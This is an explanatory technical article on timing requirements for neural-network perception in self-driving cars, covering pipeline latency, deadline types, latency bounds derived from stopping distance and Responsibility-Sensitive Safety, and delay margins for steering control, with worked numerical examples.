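# Timing requirements for deep-learning perception in self-driving cars: deadlines, latency bounds and missed deadlines

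## How a self-driving car gets from camera image to braking

An onboard computer controls a self-driving car's steering, acceleration and braking. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send it readings of the road, which software turns into commands. Much of this software now consists of deep neural networks, programs trained on large collections of examples to pick out a pedestrian in an image or estimate where a cyclist will be in two seconds.

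These networks take from a few milliseconds (ms) to several seconds to run, depending on the network and the chip, and the car keeps moving while they run. At 50 km/h it travels about 1.4 metres every 100 ms. Every braking command is therefore based on a somewhat old image of the road, and a correct detection can come too late to help. This makes driving software a real-time system, which Lipari and Palopoli (2015) define in *Real-Time scheduling* as a system whose correctness depends on both the result and when it appears.

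### One frame, from exposure to the brakes

The process starts when the camera exposes a frame. Car cameras typically read out their sensors row by row, and LiDARs scan in a similar way, so the last row shows the road slightly later than the first. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that at driving speed this effect is large enough that simulators have to reproduce it. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), a study of slow responses in driving software, gives 20 to 30 frames a second as the usual camera rate and 10 sweeps a second for LiDAR. Some cameras run much faster. The vehicle in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) carried seven cameras running at 42 to 120 frames a second.

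The raw frame then has to reach the processor that runs the networks, and software has to rebuild a colour image from it. Usually the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, registers each new frame, launches the work on the graphics processor (GPU) and waits for it to finish. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, measured the delay without any neural network by lighting an LED in front of a 60 Hz camera and timing how long the light took to appear on a monitor. The average was between 13 and 24 ms, depending on how much of the handling went through the CPU. Cheaper connections are slower, and for a roadside warning system with a USB camera, *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) puts readout, transfer and buffering at 50 to 100 ms, compared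 with 30 ms for all the processing that follows.

Next, a detection network marks the cars, pedestrians and other objects in the image. Tracking then links the detections from frame to frame, which gives each object an identity and a velocity. In Autoware, an open-source driving system that many timing researchers use as a test case, a timer triggers this work every 100 ms (Yano and Azumi, 2026, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In parallel, localization works out where the car itself is.

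Prediction estimates where the tracked objects will go, and planning computes a trajectory that avoids them. A trajectory is a list of positions for the car, each with a time attached. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda, describes a production driving computer whose trajectories have 50 points spaced 0.1 seconds apart, enough for five seconds of driving.

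A control program compares the trajectory with the car's measured position and speed, and issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. Control runs more often than planning, so it follows the latest plan until the next one arrives, using fresh measurements of the car's own motion. These measurements help keep the car on its path, but they contain no information about a pedestrian who has stepped out since the last plan.

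Actuation is the last stage, and no faster computer will shorten it. Brakes build up force gradually, which *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models as a first-order lag:

da/dt = (a_cmd − a) / τ

Here a_cmd is the deceleration the computer commands, a is the deceleration the brakes deliver, and τ is a time constant of the brake system. The brakes deliver about 63% of a constant command after τ seconds and about 95% after 3τ. Steering lags too. The measured steering angle on the test vehicle in *Drifting in the Future* (2026) trailed its command by 140 ms on average.

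The table lists typical rates in hertz (Hz, times per second). The figures for the middle stages come from Autoware and from the example pipeline in *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022). Real systems vary a good deal.

| Stage | Output | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and readout | Raw image | 20 to 30 Hz, sometimes 60 Hz or more |
| Transfer and conversion | Colour image in memory | Once per camera frame |
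| Detection and tracking | Objects with positions and velocities | About 10 Hz |
| Prediction | Likely paths of those objects | 5 to 10 Hz |
| Planning | Trajectory for the car | 5 to 10 Hz |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | 33 to 100 Hz |
| Actuation | Wheel angle and brake force | Continuous, with a lag |

### Separate modules or one network

A chain like this is a modular pipeline, made up of separate programs that each produce an intermediate result engineers can inspect and test. Neural networks do the detection, often the prediction, and in newer systems the planning. On the Honda computer, the networks run on a neural processor, a part of the chip specialised for network arithmetic, while the CPU merges their results and coordinates more than 50 software components.

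An end-to-end network replaces most of the chain. In the basic form that *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2026) describes, a single network takes the camera image and the car's own speed and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly. Others output a trajectory and leave the commands to an ordinary controller. (The phrase "end-to-end" refers here to how much of the job the network does. End-to-end latency, which comes up below, is a separate idea and applies to both designs.)

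A single network removes most handovers between modules, but the network can be slow. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed publicly available driving models on an idle workstation GPU. Four compact models took a median of 63 to 85 ms per input. Seven larger ones, built on vision-language models or on world models (networks that learn to predict how a scene will unfold), took 485 to 4,067 ms. Among the models with a benchmark score, every large one scored higher than every compact one, so a developer who chooses by score alone will tend to choose a slow model.

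Both designs can also run side by side in one car, as they do on the Honda computer. In normal operation, the car follows the end-to-end trajectory. The software uses the modular result to check that this trajectory follows the route and the traffic rules, and switches to the modular branch when it doesn't.

### The embedded GPU

Many cars and robots run their networks on an embedded GPU, a graphics processor on the same chip as the CPU. An embedded GPU usually shares memory with the CPU, whereas a desktop graphics card has its own. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robotics, the CPU and GPU compete for one memory bus (*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Power is also limited. The larger Jetson AGX Orin peaks at 50 watts, twice the Nano's limit (*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, 2026),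 and *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of tens to hundreds of watts for automotive chips. A GPU task consists of many small programs called kernels. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a scheduler on a self-driving bus, reports 323 kernels in one object-detection task. NVIDIA's default driver for embedded GPUs lets programs take turns and gives developers little control over priority or interruption (*GCAPS*, 2024). Taking turns keeps the chip busy, which is good for average speed, but the scheduler has no information about deadlines, so the detection of a pedestrian ahead can queue behind a calibration job that could have waited.

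### Latency, throughput and reaction time

Inference time is how long one network takes to process one input on given hardware. End-to-end latency is the longer time from the capture of a sensor reading to the resulting steering or braking command. On the miniature car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), inference took 2.5 ms, and the median time from capture to motor signal was 59.5 ms, most of it in wireless links and other transport. A miniature car with a tiny network exaggerates the gap, but full-size cars have one too. Huang and colleagues treat inference time as a lower bound on latency, so it can show that a model is too slow but not, by itself, that the model is fast enough.

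Latency also varies from frame to frame, which engineers call jitter. Sinha and colleagues calculate it as the longest response time minus the shortest. Tail latency is the latency at a high percentile, which only the slowest frames exceed. On the miniature car, the 95th percentile was 118.7 ms, twice the median. Shojaei and colleagues chose the 99.9th percentile for their automotive benchmark, partly because each further decimal needs many more samples and they wanted a test that finishes in about a day. At 10 frames a second, a frame exceeds the 99.9th percentile once every 100 seconds on average.

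Throughput is the number of frames that the system finishes per second. It's easy to assume that 10 frames a second means 100 ms per frame. That holds only if the computer finishes one frame before it starts the next, and a pipeline doesn't work that way. Take three stages of 100 ms each, with a new frame (A, B, C and so on) every 100 ms:

| Time (ms) | Detection and tracking | Prediction | Planning | Plan ready |
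|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | A | | | |
| 100–200 | B | A | | |
| 200–300 | C | B | A | A, at 300 ms |
| 300–400 | D | C | B | B, at 400 ms |
| 400–500 | E | D | C | C, at 500 ms |

The system produces its first plan at 300 ms and another every 100 ms after that, so its throughput is 10 frames per second. Each plan is still based on the road as it was 300 ms earlier. The number of frames in progress equals throughput times latency, here 10 × 0.3 = 3. Adding a second identical computer to process every other frame could double the throughput, but each frame would still take 300 ms.

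The Honda computer's timing is close to this example. Its cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms and its LiDAR a sweep every 50 ms, and the processing chain repeats every 100 ms. Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to planner output, within a budget of 350 ms. They took the measurements in stationary, predefined scenarios and expect more variation on busy roads, where the software has more objects to process.

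Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at 1 ms, just after the exposure of frame A. The pedestrian first appears in frame B, at 100 ms. The plan based on that frame is ready at 400 ms, so the first plan that can respond comes 399 ms after the pedestrian steps out. The system's reaction time is this interval plus the time until the first command that responds. The same software and hardware would respond about 100 ms sooner to a pedestrian who appeared just before an exposure. A faster camera helps only if the chain uses the extra frames. With a 30 Hz camera and a chain that processes one frame in three, the wait for the next processed frame can still reach 100 ms.

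Liu and colleagues split reaction time into three terms:

reaction time = wait for the next frame + processing time in the modules + stalls

Stalls occur when a frame is ready before the next module is. In Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, the module that merges camera and LiDAR results runs at the LiDAR's 10 Hz, so an object that only a camera has detected may have to wait for the next cycle. The formula can still underestimate the reaction time, because some algorithms need several frames to register a change. Theorists use the longest possible value, the maximum reaction time, together with the maximum data age, which *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) defines as the longest time between acquiring a reading and using it.

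Published latency figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the process. The Honda figure ends at the planner's output, before control and actuation. The end-to-end figures in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* leave out actuation, and almost all such figures leave out the wait for the next frame. Two systems with the same published latency of 150 ms may therefore differ by 100 ms or more in how soon the car begins to slow.

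### Hard, soft and weakly-hard deadlines

A deadline is the latest time a result may arrive. Engineers often quote 100 ms for the path from sensor to command. A result that arrives later, or never, is a deadline miss. Each stage can have its own deadline, but the whole path needs one too. Yano and Azumi stress that meeting every stage's deadline doesn't by itself bound the total delay. Safety engineers also use a different limit, the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause.

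With a hard deadline, a single miss counts as a system failure. Lipari and Palopoli give the example of an electronic brake pedal, where a late command can cause an accident. Designers try to prove in advance that no miss can occur, starting from each task's worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can take. With a soft deadline, a late result loses value but the system keeps running. A video player with 25 ms to decode each frame annoys the viewer with some blocky images when it falls behind.

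Driving perception fits neither description well. One late detection rarely matters, since a newer frame is already on its way, but a long run of them leaves the car driving on old information. Zhu and colleagues report that many driving systems settle for soft goals, such as a low miss rate, because unsynchronised sensors and varying processing times make hard guarantees difficult. However, a miss rate doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. At 10 frames a second, ten consecutive misses in a thousand frames would leave the car without a timely result for a full second, while ten isolated misses would give the same miss rate. Long runs of misses can also make a control loop unstable.

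Weakly-hard deadlines limit the pattern of missed deadlines, usually with an (m, K) rule that allows at most m misses in any K consecutive runs (*SAW*, 2020). A hard deadline is the special case in which m is zero. In an example from *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023), a task misses its deadline on the first two of four runs, which breaks a (1, 4) rule but satisfies a (2, 4) rule. Under the (2, 4) rule, a car that plans every 100 ms and discards late plans may have to use a single plan for 300 ms.

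## Latency bounds from stopping distance

A car that meets an obstacle in its lane first covers some ground at full speed while the computer works, then more ground while the brakes slow it down. Call the speed v, the deceleration a, and the time before braking begins L. The car needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a) + vL

The first term is the braking distance. A car that brakes at a constant rate takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2. The second term is the ground covered before braking starts. If d is the distance at which the car's sensors and networks can first detect the obstacle, the largest L that still avoids a collision is

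L_max = d/v − v/(2a)

In words, this is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking, minus half the time it takes to stop.

### A motorway and a city street

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry road and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop. If its detector picks up a stationary car at 70 m, it must start braking within the first 14 m, which it covers in 0.46 seconds.

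Collecting frames uses up some of that time. A single detection may be a shadow or a reflection, so driving software often waits for the object to show up in several frames before it brakes hard. Suppose it needs three frames at 10 Hz. If the object just misses an exposure, the first useful frame comes 100 ms later and the third another 200 ms after that. This leaves about 160 ms for latency, from the capture of the third frame to the braking command.

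Brake lag also reduces the latency budget. With the first-order lag described earlier, a brake system with time constant τ adds vτ − aτ²/2 to the stopping distance, provided the stop lasts much longer than τ. At road speeds, this uses very nearly τ seconds of the budget. In the motorway case, a τ of 0.1 seconds would leave 0.06 seconds, and a τ of 0.2 seconds would exceed the budget by 0.04 seconds.

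The table repeats the sum for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars on a city street, again with braking at 8 m/s².

| Case | Braking distance | Largest L | Left after three frames at 10 Hz | Left after brake lag (τ = 0.1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h, object at 70 m | 56 m | 0.46 s | 0.16 s | 0.06 s |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian at 20 m | 12 m | 0.57 s | 0.27 s | 0.17 s |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian at 15 m | 12 m | 0.21 s | None | None |
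| 30 km/h, pedestrian at 15 m | 4 m | 1.28 s | 0.98 s | 0.88 s |

In the third row, confirmation alone takes longer than the time available, so even a computer with zero latency would not prevent the collision. Slowing to 30 km/h leaves almost a second.

Frame rate matters here as much as latency. If the system processed 30 frames a second, three frames would take at most 0.1 seconds, and the motorway case would have 0.36 seconds left for latency (before brake lag) instead of 0.16. That 0.2-second gain is bigger than most developers could hope for from a faster network.

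A car that starts braking δ seconds after the latency bound is still moving at √(2avδ) when it reaches the obstacle. Even a 100 ms delay beyond the bound means a collision at about 25 km/h on the motorway and about 17 km/h in the city.

### Where the 100 ms rule comes from

None of these calculations produces the 100 ms that engineers often quote. That figure and the matching rate of 10 frames per second go back to *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2018). They needed a target for comparing types of chip for self-driving cars. They acknowledged that nobody had really defined one, and based theirs on studies of human reactions and on company material.

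Drivers take about 600 ms to react when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they don't. In a study of crash avoidance, they took 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator and 1.64 seconds to begin steering. Lin and colleagues gave 100 to 150 ms as the fastest possible human action, and concluded that a car should process traffic conditions within 100 ms to be faster.

The two sources behind that last range have little to do with driving. One is a 1985 paper on psychology in human-computer interaction. The other is Thorpe, Fize and colleagues (1996), *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, a laboratory experiment where people saw a photograph for 20 ms and had to decide whether it contained an animal. About 150 ms after the photograph appeared, brain recordings showed a signal specific to the trials where the right response was to do nothing. This measures how fast the brain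 can sort an image and doesn't include the time a driver needs to move a foot to the brake pedal.

The company sources also provide little evidence. Lin and colleagues cite design specifications from Udacity, an online-education company with an open-source car project, and the frame rate of a collision-warning product by Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They also cite, as an industry standard, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a workshop paper by three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. The paper mentions that the researchers' own software makes decisions at 10 Hz, and uses that rate to calculate that a 400 m merging manoeuvre at 16 m/s, which takes 25 seconds, involves 250 decisions. It doesn't derive the rate or set a limit on latency.

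The rule therefore doesn't include speed, braking force or distance. It also doesn't quite achieve its own aim. A system that processes a frame every 100 ms with a latency of 100 ms can take 200 ms to react, because it may have to wait up to 100 ms for the next frame. That is slower than the human action the rule was meant to beat, though still much faster than any of the driver figures. If the aim is to outdo human drivers, 600 ms would be a more natural benchmark, and many slower systems would meet it.

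Lin and colleagues found that the running time of their localization software varied a great deal, and asked designers to judge a system by its tail latency, at the 99th or 99.99th percentile or even the worst case. A system with an average latency of 100 ms therefore doesn't meet the original rule.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) used the same reasoning in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, a study of whether cars could run their networks on remote servers. They too chose a 100 ms target because it is well below human reaction times, which they put at 300 ms to 1.2 seconds. They also derived a condition from stopping distance.

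### Detection delay

Sharma and colleagues start from the same formula as above. Their "reaction-time budget" is the distance available divided by speed, minus v/(2a), which is L_max under another name. What they add is a term for the network's own slowness to notice things:

detection delay + network delay + inference time < d/v − v/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle when it first becomes visible, and network delay is the round-trip time to the server (zero if the car does the computing). Detection delay is the time from when the obstacle first becomes visible to the first frame in which the neural network detects it with enough confidence. A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, so a weak neural network may not detect the pedestrian until the car is much closer.

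This term can be much larger than the others. In their simulated braking tests, the onboard computer ran a medium-sized detector in 95 ms. The server ran a larger, more accurate version in 29 ms, with a median round trip of 22 ms, so using the server saved about 44 ms. The larger network also detected obstacles almost 20 m sooner. A car at 60 mph covers 20 m in about 0.75 seconds, roughly 17 times the 44 ms saving. A developer who shrinks a network to meet a latency target may therefore lose more time to late detection than the faster inference saves.

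The paper states explicitly that a network can finish within 100 ms and still be too slow for a particular speed and distance. Its condition leaves out the time to capture an image and move it into memory, on the grounds that this time is the same for both computers. The omission is fine for comparing the two but makes an absolute limit too generous. The condition also treats braking as constant from the moment it starts. On a real road, nobody knows exactly when an obstacle became visible, so developers have to estimate detection delay from simulations or from recordings labelled by people.

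### Obstacles that move

Most things a car has to avoid hitting are other vehicles, and these are usually moving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) extends the stopping-distance sum to them. It is a set of rules for safe driving by the same three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For one car following another, the minimum safe gap is

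d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may suddenly brake at up to a_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and from then on brakes at a_min or harder. During ρ it may do anything, and the worst thing it could do is accelerate as hard as it can, at a_acc. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that the response time has to be there because no real car could follow the rule without one.

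The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. RSS assumes the front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped. Comparing the two stopping points is therefore enough. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to d = v²/(2a) + vL.

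From this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which brakes as required whenever its gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front. The proof assumes, among other things, that the car always responds within ρ, so ρ has to be an upper bound on the reaction time.

Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, used measured reaction times for ρ. Their car can plan its trajectory either onboard or on a nearby server. In simulation, they made an object appear in front of the car and timed how long the car took to react. Across 500 runs, the 99th percentile was 0.319 seconds with onboard planning and 0.450 seconds with the server. The car may use the server only while the gap is large enough for the longer reaction time, with some allowance for switching back to onboard planning.

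Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with a_acc at 2 m/s², a_min at 6 m/s² and a_max at 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 31.6 m with onboard planning and 37.0 m with the server. The extra 131 ms adds 5.4 m to the gap, more than the 3.9 m the car covers in that time, because the formula allows for the rear car speeding up before it responds.

Dehler and colleagues chose a high percentile because the most common response time would make the safe gap too small. They argue that the 99th percentile is high enough because at 10 Hz the system exceeds it about once every ten seconds, and the next cycle, 0.1 seconds later, is very likely to be on time. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't meet the proof's requirements. Their argument relies on slow cycles coming singly, and they may well come in a row if busy traffic slows the computer down. With 500 runs, the percentile also depends on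 a handful of slow ones. A more cautious designer could add at least one full cycle to ρ, which would lengthen the safe gap by about 4 m per cycle in the example above.

The simulated figures also exclude sensing and object detection, because the simulator gives the software a ready-made list of objects. For the real test car, the onboard value was raised to 0.789 seconds, but 0.3 seconds of that was added artificially to make critical situations easier to create. The estimate for the real system is therefore about 0.49 seconds.

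### A limit for each camera

A car with a dozen cameras may have a lorry braking in front of it and an empty field to its right, and it makes little sense to process both views equally fast. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a study from Harvard and the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculates a separate latency limit for each camera from the traffic around the car.

For every road user nearby, their method looks for the largest latency at which the car could still avoid a collision by braking. It starts at 1 second and works down in steps of 33 ms. At each step it checks two conditions at some future moment:

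- The distance the car covers while reacting and braking is at most 90% of the distance to where the other road user will then be.
- The car's speed is at most 90% of the other road user's speed. If the other has stopped, the car must have stopped too.

The 10% margins are there for safety. So is the modest braking, which the authors set at 4.9 m/s² unless the car is already braking about that hard. Reaction time in the method is

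reaction time = l + K(l − l₀)

where l is the latency under test, l₀ is the system's present latency and K is the number of frames needed to confirm an object, here five. For a system now running at 33 ms, a tested latency of 167 ms gives a reaction time of about 0.83 seconds, most of it confirmation. The limit for a camera is the smallest tolerable latency among the road users in its view, and the minimum frame rate is 1 divided by that limit.

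The tests used NVIDIA's own driving software in nine simulated scenarios. In the most demanding one, the car follows another at 40 mph with traffic on both sides, and the car in front swerves away, revealing a stationary obstacle. At the worst moments, the front camera could tolerate a latency of 167 ms, or 6 frames a second, while the side cameras could tolerate 500 ms or more. The total rate required across the three cameras studied never rose above 32 frames a second, which is 36% of the 90 they would produce at 30 frames a second each, and the simplest scenario required 3%.

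They also ran the software at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second, ten times each, to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision. The calculated rate was higher than that in all nine scenarios, so the method erred on the safe side. Speed alone was a poor guide to the rate needed. The scenario at 40 mph needed about 6 frames a second, while one in which another car cut in at 70 mph needed less than one, because that car left enough room.

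The low frame rates may be misleading, because dividing 1 by the latency ignores pipelining. A pipelined system can deliver 6 frames a second with a latency of half a second, which would meet the required frame rate but exceed the latency limit used to derive it. The confirmation term is also questionable. As written, it is zero when the tested latency equals the present one, which implies that confirming an object at the present latency takes no time.

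A more serious limitation is that the method covers only road users that the car has already detected. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and not-yet-detected objects, for which a quick response matters most, to future work. A side camera with nothing in view gets a limit of one second, even though a cyclist may be about to appear. In the main tests, the calculation also used road users' actual later movements, taken from recordings. When Hsiao and colleagues ran it live with predicted movements instead, the limits fluctuated more, mostly because the predictions did. The calculation takes less than 2 ms, so a car could use it to adjust its deadlines as it drives.

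### How far the bound moves

The formula is physically sound, but its inputs are less reliable. The next table starts from the 0.46-second motorway case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Largest L |
|---|---|
| None (30 m/s, 8 m/s², 70 m) | 0.46 s |
| Speed 27 m/s | 0.91 s |
| Speed 33 m/s | 0.06 s |
| Braking 7 m/s² | 0.19 s |
| Braking 6 m/s² | None |
| Detection at 60 m | 0.13 s |
| Detection at 80 m | 0.79 s |
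| Obstacle moving ahead at a steady 10 m/s | 2.25 s |

Either a ten per cent increase in speed or a slightly slippery road removes nearly the whole latency budget, and a car can't measure its grip precisely until it brakes. Losing three metres of detection range shortens the budget by 100 ms, and a detector's range surely varies by more than that with rain, darkness and the colour of a pedestrian's coat. A figure like 0.46 seconds therefore makes the bound look much more certain than it is.

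Hsiao and colleagues found a similar sharp threshold when they varied speed at a fixed distance. With 100 m of room, 5 frames a second was enough even on a highway. With 30 m, the required rate could be high, but only for a few combinations of speeds. In most of the hard cases, no frame rate would have prevented the collision. Latency decides the outcome only in a fairly narrow range of situations, between those where almost any computer is fast enough and those where none is.

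When an object is hidden, d depends on the street layout. A parked van's position affects how far away a child behind it becomes visible, and a better detector doesn't change that distance. RSS includes a rule to be careful where visibility is limited, which in practice means slowing down.

Assumptions about other drivers matter just as much. In the RSS example with a gap of 35 m, the tolerable response time is 0.40 seconds if the front car can brake at 8 m/s², but 0.25 seconds if it can brake at 9 m/s². The rear car has no way to determine which value is correct. If no limit is assumed, the rear car must treat every car ahead as a stationary wall, and the safe gap with onboard planning grows from 31.6 m to about 88 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would bring normal traffic to a halt. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human and robot drivers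 and for wet or icy roads.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. In the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in from the next lane if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is above a value set by a formula. In conditions that the rules don't specify, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

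All these calculations also assume that the car can only brake. Sometimes it could steer around the obstacle instead, which may take less distance at high speed, but that requires a free lane and additional perception.

For a car that already has its computer, it may be more useful to run the formula the other way and solve for speed:

v = √(a²L² + 2ad) − aL

Suppose confirmation takes 0.3 seconds and latency adds another 0.3, close to the average latency from shutter to planner output that Saito and colleagues measured on the Honda computer. Ignoring brake lag, a car that detects obstacles at 70 m could drive at up to 29 m/s (104 km/h) on the dry road and still stop in time. If rain cut its braking to 5 m/s², the limit would be 85 km/h. On a dry street where pedestrians can appear 15 m ahead, the limit would be 41 km/h.

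## Latency bounds from control stability

Staying in a lane requires a steady stream of corrections, whereas stopping requires only one timely command. If the corrections rely on old measurements, the car can weave from side to side, even on an empty road.

Suppose a car is x metres to the left of the lane centre and moves back at a speed proportional to x. With no delay, x' = −kx, and the offset shrinks smoothly to zero. The constant k is the gain. At k = 2 per second, a car that is 0.5 m off moves back at 1 m/s. With a latency of L, the equation becomes

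x'(t) = −k·x(t − L)

When the car reaches the centre, the controller is still using an image from L seconds earlier, in which the car was off to the left, so it keeps steering right and the car can overshoot. If kL is below about 0.37, the delay is too short to cause overshoot. Between 0.37 and π/2 (about 1.57), the car swings past the centre, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above π/2, the swings grow.

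The value π/2 comes from the case where the car swings steadily from side to side, with x(t) = cos ωt. Its sideways speed is −ω sin ωt, and the delayed correction is −k cos(ωt − ωL). The shortest delay that makes these equal is a quarter of a cycle, so ωL = π/2, with ω = k, which gives kL = π/2.

The longest tolerable delay is 0.79 seconds when the gain k is 2 per second, and 3.1 seconds when k is 0.5. Stability therefore sets no fixed limit on latency, because an engineer can always make a car with slow perception stable by lowering the gain. However, lowering the gain also weakens the steering. A crosswind that pushes the car sideways at 0.2 m/s holds it 10 cm off centre when k is 2, and 40 cm when k is 0.5.

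### Phase margin and delay margin

Real cars respond to steering less directly because the steering motor lags, the tyres take time to build up force, and the car must turn before it moves sideways. To account for these effects, engineers imagine cutting the loop open and feeding in an offset that varies as a sine wave. The output is another sine wave, shifted in time and usually larger or smaller. At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the output is the same size as the input. If the correction at that frequency arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the car further in the direction it is already swinging. The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the correction half a cycle late at ω_c.

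A pure delay of L seconds leaves the size of the wave alone and adds a lag of ωL radians. The longest extra delay a loop can tolerate is therefore

delay margin = phase margin in radians / ω_c

For the simple car above, the crossover frequency is k and the phase margin is 90°, which gives π/(2k) again.

Suppose a lane-keeping controller has a phase margin of 60° (1.05 radians) before perception latency is counted. With a crossover frequency of 2 rad/s, its delay margin is 0.52 seconds. A more responsive controller with the same phase margin and a crossover frequency of 5 rad/s has a delay margin of only 0.21 seconds. If every correction had to pass through a chain as slow as the Honda computer's, at 296 ms, the first controller would have 26° of phase margin left and the second would be unstable.

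In *A Comparative Study of Vision-Based Lateral Control Strategies for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Taylor, Košecká and colleagues worked out how much delay would make the steering loop unstable in a Honda Accord. The car followed lane markings using conventional image processing instead of a neural network, and its vision system took 57 ms from the closing of the shutter to a new position estimate. The controller steered by the offset at a point some distance ahead. At 20 m/s with a 20 m look-ahead, the phase margin fell to zero at a delay of 0.39 seconds. With a 10 m look-ahead, a delay of 0.15 seconds was enough to make the loop unstable. Looking further ahead helps because the offset at a distant point also depends on the car's heading, so the controller can respond before the car has moved sideways.

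The 0.39-second delay that makes the steering unstable is a poor design target, though. Taylor and colleagues wanted a phase margin of 40 to 60°, but only 27.7° remained at a delay of 0.15 seconds. These figures imply a crossover frequency of about 2 rad/s and a margin of about 45° with no delay. For this car, a delay of little more than 40 ms, about a ninth of the 0.39 seconds, would therefore bring the margin below the 40° needed to keep the steering well damped.

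A better controller can recover some of the phase margin. In *Vision-Based Lateral Control of Vehicles*, Košecká, Blasi and colleagues designed one for the same car at 30 m/s, with a 15 m look-ahead and a 60 ms delay. It had a phase margin of 45° and a bandwidth of 0.45 Hz (about 2.8 rad/s). They kept the bandwidth low partly for comfort, because passengers dislike quick sideways corrections. The low bandwidth makes latency easier to tolerate, but the car corrects its path slowly.

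### The effect of sampling

The 0.21-second limit above assumes that commands are updated continuously. A computer instead sends one command per period T and holds it until the next, so the command is on average T/2 older. A common rule of thumb is to add T/2 to the latency. At 10 Hz this is 50 ms, which lowers the limit to 0.16 seconds.

For the simple car, the stability limit can be calculated exactly. If computing takes no time, each period multiplies the offset by 1 − kT, so the loop is stable when kT is below 2. If each command takes one full period to compute, the limit on kT drops to 1. With a latency of three periods, it is about 0.445. For a latency of 300 ms and a command every 100 ms, k must therefore stay below 4.45 per second. The formula for continuous commands gives a limit of 5.24 per second, and the rule of thumb gives 4.49.

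### Direct commands and tracked trajectories

When a network outputs the steering angle directly, every correction passes through it. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, the gyroscope may register the turn within milliseconds, but the steering doesn't respond until the network has processed a new image.

Delay causes the same problem on bends. *PLM-Net* (2024), a study of networks that steer from images, illustrates this with two cars entering a left-hand curve, where the car with up-to-date images turns and the one with delayed images goes straight on. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes the car start turning 6 m late. On a bend with a 500 m radius, it is then pointing 0.7° too far outwards and drifting towards the edge of the lane at 24 cm/s.

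When a network outputs a trajectory, the faster control program handles the steering, using fresh odometry (the car's own motion as measured by wheel sensors and gyroscopes). *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end driving network that works this way. The software stores the latest planned route with the car's position and heading when the sensors captured the scene. Twenty times a second, it shifts and rotates the route to allow for the car's movement since then. A small control network then computes new commands, in a cycle that takes 3.8 ms. This network also receives the age of the stored perception data, and in training it sometimes gets data that is a quarter or half a second old.

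At a crossover frequency of 5 rad/s, a 3.8 ms calculation and a 20 Hz command rate together reduce the phase margin by about 8°. A network that steers directly, with a latency of 300 ms and a 10 Hz command rate, would reduce it by 100°, more than the whole margin in the lane-keeping example. The steering motor's own lag reduces the margin further in both cases.

If odometry were perfect and the route stayed fixed to the road, perception latency would not affect the steering loop. In practice it still has some effect, because odometry drifts and a planner that draws each new route from an old estimate of the car's position can bring old errors back into the loop. Odometry also does not speed up the response to a new obstacle.

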